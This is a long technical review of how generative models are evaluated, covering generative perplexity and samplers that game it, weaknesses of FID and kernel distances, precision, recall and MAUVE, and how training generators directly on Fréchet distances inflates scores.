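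Small differences in entropy can change which model scores better. If a generator's entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token and its KL divergence stays the same, its generative perplexity falls by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues show that changing the temperature by about a tenth was enough to reverse the ranking of three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI. They say the unigram entropies are within about 0.3 of one another, but in one of the three comparisons their own figures differ by as much as 0.8.

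Pynadath and colleagues propose running each model at many temperatures, plotting generative perplexity against entropy, and comparing the curves instead of single points. Duo did better than CANDI at the entropy of real text, but CANDI did better at the perplexity of real text. The curves barely changed between 50,000 and a million training steps. Pynadath and colleagues say that the models may have stopped improving, or that generative perplexity may be too coarse to show the improvement.

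This method works only if unigram entropy ranks generators in the same order as their true entropy, which is the term the formula uses. True entropy depends on how many different texts a generator produces and how evenly it produces them. Unigram entropy measures only the variety of words within each text.

### Four ways to write nonsense

Franca and Tong tested the score with four samplers that involve no training. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in October. The samplers need only a count of tokens or phrases in the corpus:

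- **Top-k** draws tokens at random from the k most common ones, in proportion to their frequency.
- **Mirror** draws the first half of a text in the same way, from the 5,000 most common tokens, and then copies it exactly to make the second half.
- **Periodic** lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again from the top whenever it reaches the end.
- **Phrase bank** strings together five-token phrases, chosen at random from the most frequent ones in the corpus.

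Common tokens are fairly easy to predict in any context, and GPT-2 readily continues a pattern it has already seen. Each sampler exploits one or both of these facts, and none can convey a message.

Franca and Tong generated 1,024 texts from each sampler and from several published models. The texts were 128 tokens long for LM1B, a corpus of news sentences, and 1,024 tokens long for OpenWebText, a second corpus. The table shows some of the June results. FMLM is a model designed to generate text in very few steps. MAUVE compares how real and generated texts are distributed across clusters of embeddings. Its scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

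| Source | LM1B perplexity | LM1B entropy | LM1B MAUVE | OpenWebText perplexity | OpenWebText entropy | OpenWebText MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 56.9 | 4.33 | 1.000 | 17.2 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Left-to-right model | – | – | – | 40.2 | 5.61 | 0.919 |
| MDLM | 83.8 | 4.26 | 0.749 | 48.3 | 5.31 | 0.784 |
| Duo | 98.6 | 4.28 | 0.779 | 102.1 | 5.45 | 0.645 |
| SEDD | – | – | – | 125.7 | 5.65 | 0.871 |
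| FMLM, 32 steps | 78.8 | 4.19 | 0.096 | 61.0 | 5.22 | 0.402 |
| Top-k | 75.0 | 2.99 | 0.004 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 61.3 | 3.84 | 0.004 | 50.6 | 5.14 | 0.006 |
| Periodic | 29.4 | 4.16 | 0.004 | 21.6 | 5.97 | 0.004 |
| Phrase bank | 78.1 | 4.03 | 0.004 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.012 |

On LM1B, all four samplers had better generative perplexity than every trained model, and Periodic scored 29.4 against 56.9 for real text. Real LM1B text is unusually easy to beat because the corpus's builders shuffled its sentences, so GPT-2 cannot use one sentence to predict the next. OpenWebText keeps its pages intact, and there real text beat all four samplers at these settings. Periodic still beat every trained model, including the left-to-right one. The October revision gives it 19.6 instead of 21.6.

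Periodic scores so well because of its second pass through the list. An LM1B text fits exactly two passes through a 64-token list. If GPT-2 predicts the second pass almost perfectly, the average loss over the whole text is about half that of the first pass, so the perplexity is roughly the square root of the first pass's. A list with a terrible perplexity of about 860 would then score about 29.

Unigram entropy does not detect Periodic on LM1B. Each of the 64 tokens appears twice, so the entropy is ln 64, or 4.16, just below the 4.17 of the least varied trained model. It is better at detecting the other samplers, especially Top-k, and on OpenWebText it would flag Periodic for using too many different words. But in the October revision, changing the length of the list gave Periodic entropies between 5.18 and 5.64, within the range of the trained models, and perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14,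 far better than real text.

Periodic produces the same text every time, so its true entropy is zero, however many different words the text contains. Pynadath and colleagues defended unigram entropy because it approximates the average entropy at each position in the text, which is an upper limit on the true entropy per token. But an upper limit cannot be used to tell which of two generators has the higher true entropy. For Periodic, even the approximation fails, because the token at each position never changes and the entropy there is therefore zero.

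Franca and Tong also consider two repairs. The first is to subtract the generator's true entropy, leaving only the KL divergence, but 1,024 samples are far too few to estimate that entropy. If all the texts are different, the obvious estimate is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the generator could have written a hundred million texts or a trillion. The remaining divergence would also run from model to data, the direction that barely penalises the generator for omitting parts of the data.

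The second repair divides the perplexity by e raised to the per-position entropy, averaged over positions, which a thousand samples are enough to estimate. This removes Periodic's advantage over varied generators, but it gives Mirror a better score than any trained diffusion model in the benchmark. The second half of Mirror's output looks random at each position across many texts, even though the first half completely determines it in each text.

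### New rankings from distances to real text

Franca and Tong recommend comparing collections of generated and real text directly. Besides MAUVE, they use an energy distance that needs no language model and is computed on hand-picked features, such as token length and the density of names. They also use the gradient moment, which compares how training on generated text and training on real text would change a fixed model's parameters. Hoogeboom, Ruhe and colleagues (2026) proposed this measure in *Beyond Single Tokens*, where they called the reasoning behind generative perplexity a "flawed premise". They found that the gradient moment eventually got worse as they made sampling less random.

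MAUVE scores all four samplers at 0.012 or lower. The energy distance also puts them well behind the trained models. The best sampler's distance is 5.8 on LM1B and 8.7 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.1 and 3.4 for the worst trained model. The October revision adds a test based on data compression. It fits one compressor to real text and another to generated text, then counts the extra bits needed to encode each kind of text with the other's compressor. Encoding real OpenWebText took 5.94 extra bits per byte with the compressor fitted to Periodic's text, 7.85 with the one fitted to Top-k's, and at most 0.48 with any fitted to a trained model's.

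Some measures separate the samplers from the trained models less clearly. In June, Periodic's gradient moment on OpenWebText was 54.5, better than single-step FMLM's 64.6. In the revised paper, Mirror beats some trained models on two other distances, one kernel-based and one Fréchet. On LM1B, single-step FMLM has a MAUVE of only 0.010, barely above the samplers, but its samples are also close to nonsense.

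The distances also rank the trained models differently than generative perplexity does. On LM1B, FMLM with 32 steps had the best generative perplexity of any trained model but a MAUVE of only 0.096, while Duo had a worse perplexity of 98.6 but a MAUVE of 0.779. On OpenWebText, MDLM's perplexity was less than half of SEDD's, yet SEDD did better on MAUVE and energy distance, and their gradient moments were almost equal. Franca and Tong thought the two models' samples looked about equally good, with sound grammar but no coherent message.

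These new rankings also depend on how the scores are computed. When Franca and Tong raised the number of texts per side from 128 to 1,024, Duo fell from fourth to eighth place by MAUVE. Replacing the network that produces the embeddings also changed the ranks of several models, and had a far larger effect than replacing the distance formula.

### Where generative perplexity agrees with judges

The October revision also contains the best evidence for generative perplexity. Franca and Tong used four language models to compare pairs of OpenWebText samples for readability, coherence, naturalness and overall quality. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra was the most decisive judge. Across the 12 trained generators, its preferences had a rank correlation of 0.90 with generative perplexity. Including the four samplers lowered the correlation to 0.46.

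That figure comes from only one judge. Another, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons, and it ranked Top-k third of 21 sources and the left-to-right model twentieth. Nemotron and GPT-2 are also both language models, so they may share a bias toward predictable text.

Even among the trained generators, those with better generative perplexity tended to be less varied and further from real text on the kernel-based and Fréchet distances. This is compatible with the 0.90, because a judge who reads two texts at a time can tell which is more fluent but cannot see that a generator keeps returning to the same few subjects. In the compression test, text from ELF-M, another diffusion model, needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte under the compressor fitted to real text. Real text needed 0.181 extra bits per byte under the compressor fitted to ELF-M's text, which suggests that the model omits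 part of the variety of its corpus. The test considers at most two and a half bytes of context, so this is evidence about spelling and short phrases, not subject matter.

Nine raters made 300 comparisons of 35-word openings from the trained models and real text. They ranked ELF-M first, another diffusion model called Plaid second, and real text third. They ranked MDLM second from last and SEDD last, although SEDD had the highest MAUVE of the diffusion models in the June results. Each source had fewer than 50 comparisons, so differences between neighbouring ranks mean little. But the result does not support the idea that a model closer to real text by MAUVE will also produce text that reads better.

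The correlation of 0.90 comes from models that had all learned from real text, and none of them recited a list of common words. Among them, more predictable text was usually more fluent. The correlation doesn't hold for Franca and Tong's samplers because they were designed to produce predictable text that isn't fluent, much like the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. It can also fail without deliberate exploitation. The 32-bit error affected ordinary trained models, and a developer who chose the number of steps by generative perplexity alone would have picked the settings that produced the most repetition.

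## Distances between feature distributions

Unlike generative perplexity, a distance between embeddings compares generated items with real ones, treating each set as a cloud of points. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the best-known such score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for images. The paper concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classifies as real. Researchers now also use FID for image diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps.

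### How the calculation works

1. Collect a set of real images and a set of generated ones, usually 50,000 of each.
2. Pass every image through Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures. Keep the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a category.
3. For each set, calculate the mean of these numbers and their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together.
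4. Compute the distance between the two summaries.

With μ for the means, Σ for the covariance matrices, and r and g for real and generated, the distance is

FD = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the centres of the two clouds are, and the second compares their spread and shape. With a single feature, each covariance matrix is just a variance, σ², and the second term becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg. The formula then simplifies to

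FD = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images. A generator with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a distance of (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. A generator that has collapsed to a single average image has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, so its distance is (5 − 5)² + (2 − 0)² = 4. The distance penalizes collapse heavily, even though collapse gives the best possible generative perplexity.

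The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two bell curves. This version of the Wasserstein distance uses the square of the distance each point has to move. For distributions of any other shape, the formula compares only the means and covariances.

### Noise with the right mean and spread

Suppose half of the real images have a feature value of −1 and the other half +1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A generator whose outputs follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a distance of 0. Yet about 90% of its outputs are more than 0.1 away from any real value, and its most common outputs lie midway between the two groups. The true squared Wasserstein-2 distance is about 0.40. A second generator, which produces −0.9 half the time and +0.9 the other half, is nearly right but gets a worse score of 0.01.

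Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version of this test in *Rethinking FID* (2024). They compared a round bell-shaped cloud with a mixture of four smaller clouds, which they moved steadily apart. Moving each cloud a distance λ from the centre adds λ²/2 to the variance in each direction, so they kept the covariance fixed by subtracting the same amount from the variance within each cloud (*Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID*, 2024). The Fréchet distance stayed at 0 throughout, even when the four clouds were clearly separate.

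Embeddings of real images do not follow a bell curve. Inception-v3 has to separate 1,000 categories, so one would expect its embeddings to form at least that many clusters. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard statistical tests to the embeddings of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all three overwhelmingly rejected a bell curve.

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their embeddings matched the mean and covariance, the only statistics FID compares, of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of 512 held-out real photographs. The real photographs scored so badly mainly because 512 is a small sample. In a second test, Chen built a set of artificial features whose distribution had two peaks but the same mean and covariance as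 real features. With 25,000 samples, the artificial features scored 2.00, while real features scored 1.99 against other real features. A larger sample therefore removes the fakes' advantage, but FID still cannot distinguish them from real data.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* gives "practical reasons" for using only the mean and covariance. This choice matters most when someone searches for outputs that match only those two statistics. An ordinary generator that gets both right in 2,048 dimensions will usually get much else right too.

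### What the embedding leaves out

A network that has to recognise a dog in any light learns to disregard lighting. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that training for recognition makes embeddings insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, which people notice at once. Jayasumana and colleagues showed such a failure using VQGAN, a network that turns an image into tokens and back. They turned generated images into tokens, replaced each token with a random one with 20% probability, and rebuilt the images. The rebuilt images were visibly damaged, but the FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

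The categories are also a problem. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, mapped which parts of a picture most influenced FID. These parts typically lay outside the face in portraits and tended to cover one object in photographs of bedrooms. The network was responding to whatever best matched one of its 1,000 categories.

The FID can also change with details that people hardly notice. Stein and colleagues found that the FID of one face generator changed by 1.0 when they shrank the real photographs with a different method. The FIDs of two other face generators in the same study were only 0.15 apart. *TRIG* (2026), a paper on texture in generated images, cites work by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu that found similar effects from resizing and compression.

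### Bias from sample size

Suppose two sets of n items come from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true distance is 0, but by chance the two sets will have slightly different means and standard deviations. The formula squares both differences, so they can't cancel out. On average, the means contribute about 2/n and the standard deviations about 1/n, so the measured distance between two sets of 100 items averages about 0.03.

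With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about four million entries, and the error is far larger. Chen compared real features with other real features and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 samples and 1.99 with 25,000. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images to get a reliable FID for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

According to *TRIG*, Chong and Forsyth showed in 2020 that the bias depends on the model, which means it can change how models rank. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs an extreme example in 2,048 dimensions. The true distances of two distributions from a third were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the second was closer. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the first looked closer in all 100 trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. With 100,000 samples, the order was right every time.

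To remedy FID's sample-size bias, Chong and Forsyth calculate FID at several sample sizes, fit a straight line and extrapolate to an infinite sample. When Stein and colleagues tried this, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

### Distance from what?

FID measures the distance between generated images and a reference set of real images, and researchers do not always use the same reference set. Papers on ImageNet usually compare 50,000 generated images with all 1.3 million training images. Stein and colleagues used 50,000 training images instead, which raised most scores slightly. In the published figures, StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, scores slightly better than DiT-XL-2, a diffusion model (2.26 against 2.27, where lower is better). Stein and colleagues found the reverse, with 2.80 for DiT-XL-2 and 2.91 for StyleGAN-XL, although they report that changing the reference set did not affect any rankings.

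The reference set may also be unrelated to the training data. Researchers commonly score text-to-image models against COCO, whatever data they were trained on. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would still be some distance from COCO, and the score would not distinguish that distance from poor quality. The spread of the reference set also matters, even when the set suits the task. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* finds that with widely dispersed sets, FID can get worse as the images get better.

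### Two comparisons with human judgment

Stein and colleagues tested whether people could tell the output of 41 image generators from real images. Each of the 1,036 participants saw images from one generator mixed with an equal number of real ones and labelled each image real or fake. They knew that half were real and learned the correct answer after every response. After 40 practice images, each participant judged 200 test images, for over 207,000 responses. A generator's score is the share of wrong answers, so a generator whose images people could not tell from real ones would score 50%.

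StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of the 11 ImageNet models, but participants had their lowest error rate, 15.3%, when telling its images from real ones. Their error rate was 30.9% for LDM, a diffusion model with an FID of 4.29, and highest, at 33.0%, for a version of DiT-XL-2 that had the worst FID, 17.24. Stein and colleagues had generated that version's images with its developers' sampling method, which can trade variety for realism, and had set it to do so strongly.

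FID's penalty for that version is partly justified, because FID also measures variety, which nobody can judge from single images. Stein and colleagues therefore checked whether variety explained the other disagreements, and found that it did not. GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, but its variety within each category was further from that of the real photographs.

They then kept the Fréchet formula and replaced Inception-v3 with other networks. They recommend DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabeled images by predicting its own embedding of one view of an image from another view. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their published figures. A correlation of 1 means the distance orders the models exactly as the human error rate does, and 0 means no relation.

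| Images | Models | Correlation using Inception-v3 (FID) | Correlation using DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN-Bedroom (bedrooms) | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

On ImageNet, leaving out the reduced-variety version of DiT-XL-2 changes the figures to 0.14 and 0.81, so the gap does not depend on that one model. On faces, DINOv2 did not help. The figures may make DINOv2 look somewhat better than it is, because Stein and colleagues recommended it after comparing nine networks on the same human data, and each row contains only a handful of models.

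Jayasumana and colleagues tested whether FID would worsen when they deliberately made a model worse. They used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in steps. One version ran in full, with 24 steps to make a small picture and 8 to enlarge it. The other stopped after 20 and 3. Both generated pictures for the same 1,633 prompts from the same random starting points, to keep the content similar, and three raters judged each pair. The full version won 92.5% of the comparisons and the shortened one 6.9%. But the shortened version had the better FID, at 18.42 against 21.40 (lower is better).

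The raters judged images generated from PartiPrompts, a collection of prompts written to test such models, while Jayasumana and colleagues calculated FID on images generated from COCO captions. This difference seems unlikely to explain the result, because the images also visibly improved from step to step while their FID got worse. But the study covers two settings of one model, so it does not show how often FID errs in comparing models built by different teams.

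### Kernel distances

A kernel distance compares individual items without first reducing each set to a mean and a covariance. The kernel, k, is a formula that says how similar two embeddings are. For real items x and generated items y, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the two sets have the same distribution, a real item is on average as similar to a generated item as to another real one, and the three terms cancel.

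A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth s sets how quickly it falls. In the example with real values at −1 and +1 and a bell curve for the generator, a bandwidth of 1 gives 0.568 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.551, or about 0.04. The kernel distance therefore detects the difference that the Fréchet distance missed. With a bandwidth of 10, the result is less than a ten-millionth, because the kernel is close to 1 for almost every pair of points.

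The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies the same method to Inception-v3 embeddings, but its kernel is a polynomial of degree three. Chen points out that KID is 0 whenever two distributions agree on all averages of products of up to three features. It is therefore also 0 for the example, since both distributions are symmetric and their averages first differ at the fourth power. KID's advantage is that sample size doesn't bias its standard estimate. It did no better than FID in the Muse experiment, where it also gave a better score to the shortened version.

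Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD, which combines a Gaussian kernel with CLIP, a network that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. CMMD's results matched the raters' judgments in the Muse experiment, and its value rose when the researchers scrambled the VQGAN tokens. It is also stable for small sets of images. For 30,000 images, the distance calculation took 0.07 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance.

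CMMD makes little use of the Gaussian kernel's theoretical ability to detect any difference between two distributions. Jayasumana and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and set the bandwidth to 10. The kernel then varies only between 0.98 and 1, a range over which it is almost linear in squared distance. CMMD is therefore roughly proportional to the squared distance between the two mean embeddings, which is the first term of the Fréchet formula. Its good results probably come mostly from using CLIP embeddings.

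This fits Stein and colleagues' finding that the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the models almost identically when they used the same network, while changing the network changed the rankings a great deal. Franca and Tong's tests on text showed the same pattern. But *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* notes that CLIP and DINO embeddings are also built to capture what a picture shows, so they can overlook its surface details.

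### Precision and recall

A generator can fail by producing implausible images or by leaving out kinds of image it should produce, and a single distance combines the two faults. It can also give too little spread the same score as too much. If the means match and the real standard deviation is 1, generators with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 both get a Fréchet distance of 0.25.

Precision and recall measure the two faults separately. In the version Stein and colleagues used, the embedding of each real image is the centre of a ball just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball when the balls are drawn around the generated images instead. In the example, all the real values are exactly −1 or +1, so their balls shrink to points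 and precision is 0. With thousands of samples from the bell curve, some will lie very close to −1 and +1, so recall is near 1.

An isolated real image has distant neighbours and therefore a large ball, which can contain poor generated images. Two later scores, density and coverage, reduce this effect. Density is based on how many balls around real images contain each generated image, not just on whether any do. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image.

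High precision does not guarantee realism. On CIFAR10, RESFLOW's images were the easiest for participants to identify as fake, yet it had the highest precision of the 13 generators, at 0.87, close to the 0.88 of real test images. Its density was 1.91, compared with 1.01 for the test images, but its recall was 0.01 and its coverage 0.05. Its outputs were concentrated in a small region where the balls of many real images overlap. PFGM++, one of the two models that fooled people most often, had a precision of only 0.75. Stein and colleagues conclude that the Fréchet distance, computed with a good network, is a better guide to realism than precision.

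### MAUVE

MAUVE, introduced for text in 2021, uses clusters instead of balls. It embeds the real and generated texts with a language model, sorts all the embeddings into clusters, and computes the share of each set in each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for the real texts and Q for the generated ones.

Comparing the histograms directly by KL divergence would give an infinite result if a cluster contained texts from only one set. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Since R is at least λP, the divergence from P to R can't exceed ln(1/λ), or 0.69 nats for an even mixture. This divergence is large when the generator produces too few texts in clusters that contain many real ones, and the divergence from Q to R is large when it produces many texts in clusters that contain few real ones. Converting both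 divergences to a scale from 0 to 1 and varying λ gives a curve that measures the two faults separately. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve, so it combines them into one number.

The score depends on how the clusters are drawn. In the running example, with boundaries at −0.5 and +0.5, the three clusters hold 50%, 0% and 50% of the real values and 31%, 38% and 31% of the generated ones, so the score falls below 1. With only two clusters, divided at 0, both sets are split evenly and the generator gets a perfect score. More clusters reveal finer differences but need more samples, usually over a thousand texts. A flaw affects the score only if it moves a text into another cluster, and errors at the beginning or in the middle of a text may not.

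### What has changed since

The generators in these two human studies are several years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) still calls FID the most popular of these scores, and *M3-Score* (2026) reports that it appears most often in work on synthetic medical images. The problem with the embedding is worse for medical images, since Inception-v3 was trained on everyday photographs, and *M3-Score* points out that CLIP was also trained on natural images.

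Some researchers now report a second score alongside FID, such as CMMD in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025). *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) finds that images can look better while their FID gets worse, and proposes a score that combines Fréchet distances from several networks. Using several networks matters more now that developers have begun to train generators on the distance itself. *AdvFD* (2026) reports that such a generator's distance can fall much faster when measured with the network used in training than with other networks.

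Chen's alternative combines six statistics and adds a permutation test. The test repeatedly reassigns the labels "real" and "generated" at random and checks how often the resulting score is as high as the actual one. For the 512 noise images that had beaten real photographs on FID, none of 499 random reassignments gave a score as high, compared with about a third for the held-out photographs. The method also indicates whether the generated set is too narrow or too spread out. But with enough samples, such a test will reject any imperfect generator, even a very good one. It also uses the same embeddings as the older scores.

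## Training a model to lower the distance

The easiest way to lower a generator's FID is to choose which of its images to count, without changing the generator. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues tried this in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) with StyleGAN2, a GAN they had trained on portraits and four other kinds of picture.

Inception-v3 has no category for a person or a face, so it classifies portraits by accessories such as "bow tie", "seat belt" or "mortarboard". The researchers counted how many of 50,000 real portraits fell into each category. They then generated portraits and discarded any whose category had already reached its count among the real ones. The FID dropped from 5.30 to 4.70, and for the other four kinds of picture it dropped by 8 to 11%.

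In their second, more thorough method, they generated 250,000 images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights until the weighted mean and covariance were as close as possible to those of the real images. They then sampled 50,000 of these images, using the weights as probabilities. The FID for portraits fell from 5.30 to 1.78, and the reductions across the five kinds of picture ranged from 42 to 72%.

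The researchers found no clear difference in the pictures, although an improvement of that size from a better generator would be visible. Flawed images were about as common among those with the largest weights as among those with the smallest. When the researchers measured the same selections with CLIP embeddings, the distance fell by only 4 to 11%. They use the term "perceptual null space" for the room to change FID without visibly changing the images.

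CLIP did register a difference that people could see, though it might still be less sensitive. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator, the network that judges its images during training, includes a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its faces were more distorted than StyleGAN2's at a similar FID, and StyleGAN2's CLIP distance was about 40% lower. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the discriminator led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet categories found in the portraits, which unintentionally improved the FID. They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run or tuning a model's settings, but they warn about using it to compare models with different designs or training methods.

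### How FID became a training loss

Researchers can also train a generator to lower the distance directly, because they can calculate how a small change in any generated image would change the distance. But a reliable FID needs many images, and training adjusts the generator after each small batch. Calculating the effect of every image in a set of 50,000 at each adjustment would take far too much computation. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports that training on distances estimated from single batches of 1,024 images worsened a generator's FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

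The paper's method, FD-loss, estimates the distance from a long run of recent images but adjusts the generator using only the latest batch. It starts with a generator that has already been trained in the usual way:

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the real images' embeddings once and store them.
2. Generate 50,000 images and use their embeddings to start a running mean and a running average of products, from which the covariance follows.
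3. Generate a batch of 1,024 images and embed them with the same fixed network.
4. Update the running averages, giving the old values a weight of 0.999 and the new batch a weight of 0.001.
5. Calculate the Fréchet distance between the running statistics and the stored ones.
6. Adjust the generator to lower this distance, treating the old averages as constants, and return to step 3.

After the first step, the generator's training uses only the mean and covariance of the real images, not the images themselves. Take the earlier example of a feature with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones. The loss pushes an image with feature value x in proportion to x − 3. An image at 4.5 moves up, towards the real mean, while an image at 2 moves down, away from it, because the generated set is too narrow. The push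 on each image therefore depends on how the whole generated set differs from the real one, and it can improve the set's match without making that image a better picture.

pMF-B is a generator that produces an image in a single step. Training it with the method on Inception-v3 embeddings lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81. A version of the method that stored the embeddings of the last 50,000 images, instead of running averages, reached 0.89.

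### One network in training, six in testing

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are separate from its training photographs, have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. By this measure, pMF-B's images were closer to the training photographs than these real photographs were.

The researchers then measured the distance with other networks. Different networks give distances on different scales, so they divided each distance by the one for the validation photographs. A ratio of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training set as the validation photographs are. Their six-embedding score, FDr⁶, averages this ratio over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained to match pictures with text.

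The table gives the results for pMF-B. Each row from the third on shows the generator after training on a different embedding. Every column except FID is a ratio, and lower is better in every column.

| Embedding used in training | FID | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real validation photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
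| None (generator before FD-loss) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
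| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Among the generators trained on a single embedding, each did best on the embedding used to train it. Training on Inception-v3 cut the FID by 76% but FDr⁶ by only 21%. Training on SigLIP more than doubled the FID but cut FDr⁶ by 57%. The researchers inspected samples and judged that the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best images, and that those trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure. They also thought the Inception-trained generator's images looked better than the original's. In this experiment, training on FID improved the images, but by much less than the drop in FID suggested.

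FDr⁶ is also biased toward the networks with the largest ratios, because it is a plain average of ratios. Before training, SigLIP and CLIP accounted for about two thirds of pMF-B's score and Inception-v3 for about 2%. A generator trained on SigLIP therefore has an advantage. The CLIP column is better evidence because no generator in the table was trained on CLIP. The generator trained on three embeddings did best in that column. The researchers say that FDr⁶ does not replace human judgment, since it depends on the choice of networks and still compares only means and covariances.

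### Two hundred evaluations against one

Other results in the same paper look like stronger evidence of harm. JiT is a family of generators that normally refine an image over 50 steps and run the network 200 times per image. The researchers used FD-loss to convert each one to run the network only once per image.

| Generator | FID, original | FID, trained on Inception-v3 | FDr⁶, original | FDr⁶, trained on Inception-v3 |
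|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B (smallest) | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H (largest) | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

In all three, the FID improved greatly while the six-embedding score got worse. But the original generators ran the network 200 times and the trained ones only once, which may explain the worse score. When the original JiT-L produced images in one step, its FID was 291.59 and its FDr⁶ was 214.75. Training on Inception-v3 made both scores far better than that.

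But the restriction to one step cannot be the whole explanation, because JiT-B also used one step when it reached an FDr⁶ of 5.53 after training on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together. The gap between 5.53 and 22.48 comes from the choice of embeddings. This shows that Inception-v3 alone was a poor guide for the conversion, but it doesn't show that lowering the FID damaged images that had been better before.

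Two experiments with pMF-B avoid the problem, because the model produces images in one step both before and after training. In one experiment, the researchers stored the embeddings of the last 500,000 images, many of them from out-of-date versions of the generator. FID improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but FDr⁶ worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

The other was a stress test. The researchers made each adjustment 100 times larger than usual and optimised scores based on Inception-v3, including the Inception Score, which rises when the network classifies individual images confidently and the set covers many categories. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. The FID was 2.09, still better than before training. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

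### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD*, published in August 2026, calls it "Fréchet hacking" when the distance used in training keeps falling but the images, or distances measured with other networks, stop improving or get worse. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers froze the generator pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower the FID. The pattern covered the images with visible fine-grained artifacts, yet the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56 with the same number of steps.

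A learned noise pattern is a designed attack that ordinary training might never find, so the researchers also followed JiT-B while it trained on Inception-v3 embeddings. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. The generator was already producing images in one step at both points, so this comparison avoids the confusion in the earlier JiT results. However, the 8.5% rise is modest, and the comparison covers only one generator and one held-out network. It doesn't show how often the two measures move in opposite directions during ordinary training, or how much worse the images looked.

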